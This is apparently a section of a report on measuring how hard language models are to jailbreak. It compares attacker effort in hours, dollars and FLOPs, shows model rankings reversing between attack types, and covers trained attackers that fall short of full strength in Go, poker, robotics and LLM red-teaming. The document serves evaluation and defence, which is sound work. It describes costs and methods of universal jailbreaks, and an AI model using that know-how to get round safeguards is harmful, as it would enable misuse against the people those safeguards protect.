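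The time needed to break a model depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also said that the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to break, while those from others take about five hours. In 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute had developed a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Comparing those six hours with the seven for biology doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is slightly easier to break, because the requests are of different kinds.

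Luck matters as well, particularly if each time comes from a single search. Suppose that two models are equally hard to break, and that an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. The probability that one model takes at least *r* times as long as the other is then

2 / (1 + *r*).

A tenfold gap, such as 30 minutes against five hours, would arise between equally hard models 18% of the time. A 40-fold gap, like the one in the institute's report, would arise about 5% of the time. Real experts learn as they go, which makes their times vary less than this, but they also differ in skill, which makes their times vary more. The large gaps probably reflect real differences between models, but a gap between five hours and seven is very weak evidence of one.

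Experts' hours are comparable only if the experts had similar help. OpenAI says the access it gave testers in its work with the institute on biological safeguards included unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could test others separately. An outsider without this access would probably have needed longer. The institute also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

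The hours attackers spend can be hard to count. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of safeguards developed by Anthropic, the researchers invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and estimated their effort from usage logs, checking the method against a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the upper end is more than twice the lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants reported their development time with each attempt.

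A tester who attacks model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday has a day's practice before starting on B, and B may leak more for that reason alone. A second tester who takes the models in the opposite order would help separate the effect of the testers' practice from the weakness of the models.

### Money

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to break a model. The researchers, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested leading models in June and July 2026. They built attacks by combining 67 known techniques, and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

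Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per universal jailbreak was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. This average is the total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the tests cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average was higher mostly because the tests found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks in Grok, and partly because testing Gemini cost about 1.4 times as much.

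The researchers calculate the cost of each attempt from its length and the company's prices. If Google doubled its prices, Gemini's cost per jailbreak would double too, even though the model would give the same replies. Cost per jailbreak is a reasonable way to predict which model an attacker with $300 would target, but a misleading way to measure how well a model refuses.

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and stops on finding it. Roughly,

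cost ≈ price per attempt × number of combinations tried × attempts per combination.

Their attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. A combination that passes gets a full test of about 100 requests. The median cost across the five fields was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini. The dollar figures depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends, but Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried.

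The random search found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives a lower bound of $14,200 per field on the cost of finding one for either model. The bound rests on the *rule of three*: if *n* independent tries all fail, the true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. A test with twice as many tries, all failing, would have produced a bound about twice as high for the same model. The bound therefore depends as much on the size of the search as on the safeguards, and it cannot rank the two models. In biology it applied to all four models, so the random search could not rank any of them there.

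The sums also leave out the attacker's skill. When one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Grok then had 1.7 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini, down from 3.5 times. Grok still looks weaker, but much of its apparent disadvantage depended on the attacker choosing blindly.

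Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has their software, and they describe their dollar figures as a relative comparison for anyone without it. They also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, partly because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

### Computation

In cryptography, the *work factor* of a system is the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. They report the count in trillions (TFLOPs). A FLOP is the same on any chip, so the count does not depend on the speed of the tester's computer.

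A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* FLOPs to process *L* tokens, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. One step of a template attack then costs about

2 × *N*(target) × *L*(reply) + 2 × *N*(judge) × *L*(judge input).

An *iterative rewriting* attack uses another model to revise the prompt after each failure, so it adds a similar term for that model. The gradient-based attack adds about 131 × 2 × *N*(target) × *L*(prompt). Of the 131, 128 are for testing candidate strings, and the other three allow for choosing which strings to test.

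The researchers use these amounts of computation to draw a *risk-compute curve* for each model and attack. They let the attack run for up to ten steps, stopping on each request at the first success. For every step count, they plot the average computation spent per request against the share of requests that succeeded. The curve resembles the ASR@k curve, except that the horizontal axis measures computation instead of attempts. They summarise it by the computation needed to reach 50% success. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, they record infinity, which only means that ten steps were not enough.

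The study covers ten models, three families of attack, two sets of requests and ten random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Nine models faced all three attacks directly, while the tenth faced only strings prepared on another model.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is about 15 times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter version. To reach 50% success, the gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation on the larger model (399.7 TFLOPs against 20.0), but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much (22.8 against 8.2). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little.

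Much of this increase follows from the cost formula, which includes the cost of running the target. A target 15 times as large costs about 15 times as much to run, so the cost of the gradient-based attack could rise almost 15-fold even if it needed the same number of steps on both models. Extra resistance has to explain only the remaining factor of about 1.3, or somewhat more after accounting for the fixed cost of the judge.

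The judge distorts the template result in the other direction. Judging takes the same compute whichever model is under attack, so it hides part of the difference in model size when the attack itself takes little compute. Suppose, for illustration, that judging a reply takes seven times as much compute as generating it with the small model. One step then takes 8 units of compute on the small model and 22 on the large one, or 2.75 times as much. Nearly all of the reported increase could arise in this way, even if the larger model refused no more requests than the small one.

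The success rates after ten steps avoid this problem because they don't depend on the cost formula. Success fell from 99% on the small model to 73% on the large one under the gradient-based attack, but only from 99% to 94% under templates. The larger model therefore does resist the gradient-based attack better, and its advantage is greater there than against templates, but "20 times" greatly overstates that advantage.

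Whether it is fair to count the target's and the judge's computation as attacker effort depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded the target has to run it, and a bigger model takes more computation, but a customer at the bakery's chat window pays nothing for the model's computation. The rewriting attack needs the judge because it uses the verdict to plan its next prompt. An attacker using templates could read the reply instead.

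He and colleagues prefer counting calls to measuring computation for two reasons. Outsiders generally cannot know how much computation a closed model uses, but they can count its replies. Two attacks can also use the same total computation while one calls the target a few times and the other calls it hundreds of times. Ehghaghi and colleagues counter that FLOPs put very different attacks on one scale and can be converted into energy or money. For hosted models, He and colleagues have the better argument. A gradient-based attack, however, needs the model's weights, so the attacker is normally running a private copy and is limited by computation rather than calls.

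Developers sometimes report the total computation used in attacks. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That is evidence of a serious search, but comparing GPT-5.6 with another model also requires knowing what the search found and what the same search would have found in the other model.

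### Equal effort, opposite rankings

Even when attacker effort is equal, the ranking of two models can depend on how the attacker uses that effort. The clearest case in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues is Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training through reinforcement learning. The two models are the same size, so running either one takes about the same compute per token, and the problem with the cost formula largely disappears.

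| Attack | Success after ten steps: Qwen3-4B | Success after ten steps: SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50%: Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50%: SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |
| Iterative rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety-trained model looks much less safe than the other model under the gradient-based attack, much safer under iterative rewriting, and about as safe under templates. The 95% intervals around these success rates extend at most two percentage points either way, so variation between seeds does not explain the reversal. On the other set of requests, the rates were 28% and 63% for the gradient-based attack, 96% and 74% for rewriting, and 83% and 84% for templates.

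The curves for iterative rewriting also cross. The original model is safer than SafeRL when the attacker uses very little computation. SafeRL is safer by the time the attacker has used 31.3 TFLOPs per request, when attacks on the original model have reached a 50% success rate and attacks on SafeRL have not.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned from harmful requests in ordinary language, while the gradient-based attack finds odd character strings unlike anything in that training. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other effects of the training. Ten steps is also a short run for this kind of attack; the string-optimising attack in the earlier comparison with 392 replies ran for 500. Neither 36% nor 67% is therefore a good guide to what a patient attacker with access to the weights could achieve.

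The results of He and colleagues contain a similar reversal between two OpenAI models, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and the older GPT-4o. Each attack below could call the target up to 100 times per request, and the same judge scored all the replies. He and colleagues used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, which are public sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | HarmBench: gpt-oss-20b | HarmBench: GPT-4o | JailbreakBench: gpt-oss-20b | JailbreakBench: GPT-4o |
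|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the text | 92.0% | 54.5% | 79.0% | 57.0% |
| Iterative rewriting | 41.0% | 78.5% | 30.0% | 69.0% |
| Tree search over rewordings | 58.0% | 85.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% |
| Reuse of strategies that worked before | 38.5% | 72.5% | 30.0% | 76.0% |
| Evolving collection of prompts | 72.5% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o appears much safer than gpt-oss-20b when tested with random changes, but much less safe when tested with iterative rewriting. Both rankings hold on both sets of requests. The ranking under iterative rewriting also stayed the same when Mistral-7B replaced Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model.

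A possible explanation is that attacks which rewrite their prompts rely on information in the target's replies. He and colleagues note that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, which may have given the strategy-reusing attack little useful information. Attacks that make random changes don't need this information. If this is right, the two models have different weaknesses, and there is no single level of robustness for the attacks to measure.

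Averaging over attacks doesn't remove the difficulty, because the average depends on which attacks are included. Across all 11 attacks on HarmBench, the average success rate was about 61% for gpt-oss-20b and 65% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the lower rate under six of the attacks and gpt-oss-20b under five, and three of the 11 gaps were 1.5 points or less. Adding a few more attacks based on random changes would give GPT-4o the lower average, while adding more based on rewriting would widen gpt-oss-20b's lead.

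Some rankings are more stable. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared how their models ranked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. With the attack held fixed, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for success rates and between 0.98 and 1.00 for the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate. Among four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model from successive training stages, one version was the safest under all three attacks and on both benchmarks.

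This agreement is partly due to JailbreakBench taking some of its requests from HarmBench, and partly to the range of models, which runs from one with no safety training to some that are hard to break and makes most of the order easy to get right. Two closely matched models are harder to rank consistently. In the table above, the evolving collection of prompts makes GPT-4o look safer on HarmBench but less safe on JailbreakBench.

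Changing the attack seems to change how the models rank more than changing the requests does. Across the nine models tested with all three attacks, the rank correlation of success rates on HarmBench is about 0.92 between the gradient-based and template attacks, 0.89 between the rewriting and template attacks, and only 0.71 between the gradient-based and rewriting attacks.

The bakery owner can narrow the choice by asking which attacks the attacker can use. Customers using a chat window can't run a gradient-based attack on the model behind it, though they might save effort by preparing an attack string on another model and reusing it. Against the other two attacks, SafeRL does better or about as well once the attacker has several attempts.

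An attacker who has the weights can use all three attacks and will presumably choose the one that works best on each model. Within ten steps, the best attack on the original Qwen3-4B is rewriting, with 98% success, and the best on SafeRL is templates, with 83%. By this standard SafeRL is safer, even though it does far worse than the original under the gradient-based attack. By the same standard, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o are practically tied. The best of the 11 attacks succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench requests to one and 98.5% to the other, and needed fewer than four calls per request on average for either.

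## Whether a trained attacker has reached full strength

Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal strength when the attacker has to learn. Suppose the bakery's owner replaces the human tester with a program that learns by practising on the model, and runs it for a week against each model on the same computer. It gets 40 recipes from model A and 70 from model B. Model A may be harder to break. Or the program may have reached full strength against B while it was still improving, or had got stuck, against A. The owner can't tell which from the two scores alone.

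### The best possible attacker

Game theory has a name for the attacker the owner would like to use. A *best response* to a fixed player is the strategy that does that player the most damage. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, study games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each game has a value *v*\*, the expected result that a perfect player can secure against anyone. A player with strategy π falls short of this by

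δ(π) = *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where *b*(π) is the best response to π, and *v*(π, *b*(π)) is the player's expected result against it. The *exploitability* of a pair of strategies, one for each seat in the game, is the average of δ over the two seats.

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player just breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. To show how weak the rock player is, an opponent has to use the best response, which is to always play paper and win every game.

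The same idea applies to a jailbreak test. Let α(*M*, *a*) be the probability that attacker *a* achieves a goal against model *M*. The exploitability of *M* is then

*E*(*M*) = max α(*M*, *a*),

where the maximum runs over every attacker that the threat model allows. A tester has only the attacker that training happened to produce. Leaving aside chance and judging errors,

measured rate of *M* = *E*(*M*) − *s*(*M*), with *s*(*M*) ≥ 0.

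The shortfall *s*(*M*) is the part of the model's weakness that the attacker failed to find. It depends on the model, the training method, the budget and the seed. Since it can't be negative, a trained attacker's success rate is a lower bound on exploitability, as Gleave and colleagues noted about their simulated robots. If an attacker gets 70 of the 100 recipes out of model B, then B's exploitability on those 100 recipes is at least 70%.

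Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives

rate(B) − rate(A) = [*E*(B) − *E*(A)] − [*s*(B) − *s*(A)].

Suppose that both models have an exploitability of 80%. If the attacker falls 10 points short of that against B and 40 points short against A, the measured rates are 70% and 40%, and the entire gap comes from the attacker. If A's exploitability were 85% and the shortfall against it 45 points, A's measured rate would still be 40%, although A would be easier to break than B.

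The ranking can be right even if the attacker isn't at full strength. If it fell 20 points short against both models, the measured 30-point gap would still be correct. The ranking is right as long as the shortfall against A exceeds the shortfall against B by less than 30 points, but the tester doesn't know either shortfall.

The owner also can't rank the models from the lower bounds alone. To call A safer, the owner needs an upper bound on A's exploitability, and failed attacks can't provide one. A mathematical proof sometimes can, but Gleave and colleagues noted in 2019 that the available methods were practical only in simple environments.

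### Shortfalls in games with known answers

For some games and very simple players, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly and see how much of it a learned attacker finds. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible continuations, and gave it access to its opponent's strategy. They tested this attacker on three very bad poker players and compared it with an older, hand-built search that relies on a poker rule of thumb. The figures below are in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per game, summed over the two seats.

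| Player | True value | Learned attacker | Hand-built search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned attacker found 99% of the random player's weakness but only 69% of the weakness of the player who always calls. The hand-built search found a larger share of the weakness of the player who always calls than of the random player's, because its rule of thumb assumes an opponent who always calls. Both methods ranked the three players correctly, but the learned attacker makes the difference between always folding and always calling look like 0.11 instead of 0.83.

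An attacker that falls short of full strength can also exaggerate a difference. In Leduc poker, a much smaller game, the true values were 4.74 for a random player and 4.78 for a player trained by reinforcement learning. With a neural-network version of the attacker, the measured values were 4.07 and 4.46, so the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.39.

Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing against itself. The attacker learned to exploit a version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believe that it never won a game against these later versions, and so never received a reward to learn from. The chess program was far from unbeatable, since even with its full search it couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5. The attacker's failure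 was therefore poor evidence that the later versions were robust.

### Attackers that got stuck

Some of the robot attackers trained by Gleave and colleagues also fell short of full strength. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, and ordinary opponents did better. Because the rules allow ordinary opponents as attackers, these two victims must have been more exploitable than the trained attacker's score suggested.

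The attack did much worse when four-legged robots played the same game. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. But they tuned the attacker's training settings only on two humanoid games, so part of the difference may come from worse tuning for the four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it further against the blocker that had learned to win by lying down. That blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new attackers against the defended runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had.

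*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated this contest on a much larger scale with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games by luring it into misjudging a ring-shaped group of stones, although the attacker loses to amateurs. The paper tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The paper's attackers could query the defended programs but had no access to their weights.

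| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack | Earlier attacker, trained further | 92% | 8% |
| Positions from the attack | New attacker with a different strategy | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 81% | under 5% |

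Before its extra training, the attacker in the first row had never beaten the defended program. Even when the transformer program searched 65,536 positions per move, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The nine rounds show how attackers that get stuck can make a ranking misleading. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight did comparatively well against the attackers trained on them, but the attacker from round nine beat every defender, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that those three defenders were no more robust than the last one, and that their attackers had got stuck. The researchers also stopped training an attacker once it won most games at a set depth of search or used up its budget, so even the successful attackers might have improved with more training.

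The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the final defender searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, its win rate levelled off at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days of training. But the attacker from round nine won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 positions per move, 16 times as much search. Someone who saw only the first attacker's learning curve could therefore wrongly conclude that the defender was almost unbeatable at 4,096 positions.

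*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and attackers trained to exploit fixed versions of Solly. In a small three-player game, the attackers' reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the researchers treat the score as a lower bound on how exploitable it is, because a better attacker might win more.

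### Settings that suit one target

Before training an attacker, the tester chooses its *hyperparameters*, settings such as how much the attacker changes its behaviour after each batch of experience. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that tuning these once and using them against every model can favour some models over others.

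One study trained simulated robots with six different defences against attackers that slightly distort what the robot senses. The stronger the attacker, the lower the robot's reward. The researchers ran one type of attack against each defence with 432 combinations of settings. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5% of combinations, about 22, and measured how much the lists overlapped using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would have a similarity of 0.1.

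The overlap was low, and Andam and colleagues conclude that testers must tune attackers separately for each defence. Low overlap could also arise if many combinations were about equally strong and chance decided which made the top 5%. Comparing the lists from two runs against the same defence could show how much of the low overlap is due to chance.

Their full test ran 2,328 trained attackers of three types against each robot, while most earlier work used between 30 and about 200. The number of different settings is smaller, because 1,296 of these attackers come from 432 combinations of settings, each trained with three seeds. The results for a two-legged walking robot show why the number of attackers isn't enough by itself. PA-ATLA is an existing defence that trains the robot in alternation with an attacker, and Advis is the researchers' own defence.

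| Type of attack | Attackers trained | Lowest reward with PA-ATLA | Lowest reward with Advis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 432 | 1,624 | 3,190 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 4,701 | 2,155 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 3,737 | 3,620 |
| Lowest of all | 2,328 | 1,624 | 2,155 |

PA-ATLA looks more than twice as robust as Advis when only SA-RL attackers are used, but Advis looks almost twice as robust as PA-ATLA when only Robust SARSA is used. All the attackers worked under the same limit on how far they could distort what the robot sensed. SA-RL was the strongest of the three attacks against Advis. Against PA-ATLA, none of the 600 SA-RL attackers brought the robot below 4,701 points, while Robust SARSA brought it down to 1,624, so SA-RL fell short by more than 3,000 points despite a large search.

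Even the lowest scores probably make the defences look slightly stronger than they are. Andam and colleagues chose which version of each defence to report by testing several versions against the full set of attackers, which favours versions that these particular attackers happen to handle badly. Using the same method for all six defences makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that the bias is equal.

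A tester who trains many attackers has to combine their results. Suppose the bakery's owner tries 100 settings against each model. Against model A, 95 settings get nothing and five get 90 recipes each. Against model B, all 100 get 30. The average is 4.5 recipes for A and 30 for B, but an attacker who can choose the best setting would get 90 from A and 30 from B. The average also depends on how many bad settings the tester included. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, a robot that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of a robot that never did.

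They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers, which statisticians call *conditional value at risk*. The percentage chosen can change which defence does better. On the walking robot, Advis did better than a defence called SA-Reg when the average covered up to the worst 2% of attackers, and worse when the average covered more.

Tuning attackers thoroughly takes a lot of compute. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou estimate that a full set of attackers takes about 1,382 CPU-hours for one defence in one environment: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust SARSA. Testing eight defences in three environments took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting training the robots and choosing which to report.

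That is about 36 minutes per attacker, because the robots' networks are tiny. A single Go attacker takes 1,401 GPU-days, so nobody is likely to try hundreds of settings for one. Choosing settings at random takes less compute but is less thorough. Andam and colleagues tried between 7 and 56 random settings for Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA. None produced a stronger attack than their full grid did, although the results got closer to the grid's as the number of settings grew.

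### When a weak search exaggerates a defence

An attacker that searches without learning can fall short in the same way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes attacks on models that choose which passages a search engine shows. The attacker makes small changes to the letters and words of an irrelevant passage until the model ranks it first. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one they had trained to resist such changes.

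| Search | Most versions the attacker could try | Success on ordinary model | Success on trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 8,192 | 72% | 9% |
| Larger | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78% |

With the larger search, the apparent benefit of the training fell from 63 percentage points to 22. The trained model did better in both searches, but a tester who ran only the smaller one would have thought it fairly robust. The gap shrank partly because the ordinary model's rate was already near 100% and had little room to rise. With an even larger search, almost any change would have to come from the trained model's rate.

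### Language models as attackers

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn the small model Qwen3-8B into an attacker. On the kinds of goals used in training, the best version of the attacker succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On other kinds of goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. An attacker that is close to full strength on one list of goals can therefore be far from it on another.

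The researchers also tried rewarding the attacker for variety. This sometimes improved its results on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced a very poor attacker. If a run collapsed against the bakery's model A but succeeded against model B, the owner could measure a large difference in attack success between two identical models.

Most trained attackers stop learning once the attack begins. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes one that keeps updating its weights while attacking each goal. With a budget of 120 samples, these updates raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and they helped in every combination tested. Without them, the attacks were therefore at least 16.5 points short of full strength on average. Both versions used the same number of samples, but the updates required more computation.

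*Red-TTT* also changes what the attacker learns to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average success of an attacker's messages, but ASR@120 requires only one success per goal. An attacker trained on the average may repeat one fairly reliable approach when trying many different ones would work better. Its average success could then stop improving while the attacker is still far from a best response.

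An attacker's general ability also limits what it can find. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared attackers and targets by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks succeeded more often with more capable attackers and less often against more capable targets. Attackers were highly effective when they were at least as capable as the target, but lost their advantage when the target was more capable.

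The same attacker can therefore fall short of full strength by very different amounts on a weak model and a strong one. If the bakery's program is more capable than model B but less capable than model A, A's lower attack success rate may last only until a rival gets a better program. Capability doesn't explain everything, since four early Llama models were notably more robust than their capability scores would predict. A threat model should still specify how capable the attacker is, and testers should replace the attacker as better ones become available.

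*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the strongest type of attack differed between three Anthropic models. A single persuasive message, with no feedback or search, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1 this was within a percentage point of a full tree search, but on the other two models the search did much better. A tester who used only the persuasive message would therefore underestimate how vulnerable the other two models are and exaggerate how much weaker Fable 5.1 is.

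### Checking the attacker before comparing the models

Testers can look for signs that an attacker has not reached *convergence*, the point at which further training no longer makes it noticeably stronger. The simplest check is the learning curve, which shows how the success rate changes with training. If the curve is still rising for model A but has levelled off for model B, the comparison is premature. But a flat curve doesn't show that the attacker is near its maximum. The Go attacker that levelled off at 4% was stuck, and an attacker that never wins may have a flat curve because it has no wins to learn from.

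A tester can also double the training budget for both models. Suppose this raises the bakery program's score from 40 to 58 on A and from 70 to 73 on B. The program was then originally at least 18 points below full strength against A, and the gap between the models has halved from 30 points to 15. If neither score changes, slow improvement becomes a less likely explanation for the gap. However, more of the same training may not help an attacker that is stuck, and doubling the budget can be too small a change to reveal a problem. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, the larger search could try 16 times as many versions as the smaller one.

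Restarting the training with a new seed helps to detect bad luck, and it helps more if the attacker also has a different starting point. Tseng and colleagues began some runs from an early, less specialised version of the original Go attacker, and one of these runs found a strategy that didn't involve rings of stones. But restarts can't reveal a weakness that the training method always misses. SA-RL seems to have missed a weakness in PA-ATLA in this way.

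Tuning the attacker separately for each model addresses the problem that Andam and colleagues found. For a fair comparison, the tester should try the same number of settings on each model and choose the best one using goals that don't count towards the final score. Otherwise a lucky setting will look better than it is. Even then, the tester learns nothing about settings or methods that weren't tried.

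Running every trained attacker against every model takes less compute because it requires no further training. If the attacker trained against B gets 60 recipes from A, then A's exploitability is at least 60%, and the 40 that A's own attacker got was too low. The Go researchers used this check to discover that three of their defenders had merely faced weak attackers. It can't reveal a weakness that all the attackers have missed.

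Testing an attacker on a target whose exploitability is known gives some idea of how far the attacker usually falls short. But in the poker results, an attacker that missed only 1% of one player's weakness missed 31% of another's, so a good result on a practice target doesn't guarantee a similar one on the model the owner cares about.

These checks can show that a score is too low, but not that it is high enough. If several of them leave both models' scores unchanged, the attacker's weakness becomes a less plausible explanation for a 30-point gap. The same result is weaker evidence about a three-point gap, which could arise if the attacker fell slightly further short of full strength against one model than against the other.

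### When difficulty in learning counts as security

An attacker's shortfall may itself be a kind of safety. If a week of training gets only 40 recipes out of model A, a rival baker who also has a week may do no better. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. The strong program is still the better player, and this would show in how much training an attacker needs to beat it. Tseng and colleagues call the same idea *training-compute robustness*, which is high when training an attacker to defeat the program takes a lot of computation.

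This is reasonable to measure, but it is a different estimand. Instead of *E*(*M*), the owner would compare the highest success rate that any attacker could reach with a training budget *b*. The tester can still fall short of that maximum. If the program did badly against A because of a poorly chosen setting, that would not protect A, since a rival with a better setting could get more recipes in the same week.

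The compute needed to train an attacker also depends on where the attacker starts. The attacker that beat the defended KataGo in 92% of games was an older attacker with some extra training, which took little compute compared with KataGo's own training. An estimate based on training an attacker from scratch would have overstated the compute needed to break the defence.

Some of the computation needed to train an attacker goes to running the target. When the defended Go program searched 1,024 positions per move instead of 256, the separately trained attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation to learn to beat it. Tseng and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the extra computation used to play the practice games. That extra computation deters only attackers who have to run the target themselves, and the same is true of the extra computation a larger language model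 needs.

Once someone has trained an attacker, others may be able to reuse the attacks it found with little effort. A human expert could reproduce several of the Go attacks by hand after seeing how they worked. If the first rival needs a week to find messages that get recipes out of model A and then posts those messages online, the next rival needs only a few minutes.

Making a model harder to attack protects it when each attacker has to repeat the work and has limited resources. In the study by Tamber and colleagues, the attacker needed an average of 263 rounds of edits on the trained model and 63 on the ordinary one, counting each failed attack as 512 rounds. If the attacker has to query the search engine to test each edit, and the engine blocks anyone who sends too many queries, the training protects the model even though a patient attacker usually succeeds.

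The bakery's owner could therefore plot the success rate against the amount of training for both models, using the strongest attacker found at each amount. Suppose the success rates are 40% for A and 70% for B after 1,000 practice conversations, and 80% for both after 10,000. Judging by these attackers, model A is safer against a rival who can run only 1,000 conversations. It has no advantage against one who can run 10,000, or who can get a copy of an attacker already trained that much.

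## Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

One model can leak more recipes than another just because the tester's messages happened to suit it. The bakery's tester can choose messages in three ways. In a *static attack*, the tester sends both models the same fixed set of messages, perhaps copied from a website. In a *transfer attack*, the tester develops messages on a different model, called the source model, then sends them to A and B. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester tailors messages to A and B separately.

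| Attack | What is equal for A and B | What may differ | What a lower rate for A supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The messages | How well the messages suit each model, and whether its developer trained it on them | A resists these messages better |
| Transfer | The messages and the work of developing them | How closely each model resembles the source model | A is safer from attackers who practise on that source model |
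| Adaptive | The procedure and budget, if the tester takes care | The messages, and the attacker's skill and luck on each model | A is harder to break for this kind of attacker, at this budget |

Static and transfer attacks overlap because nearly all published jailbreaks were developed on particular models. Nasr and colleagues point out that public test sets reuse prompts that worked on earlier models when the prompts were published. A static test therefore also has source models, even if nobody remembers which ones.

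### Resemblance to the source model

Jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models that process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sent each model 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten replies to each prompt.

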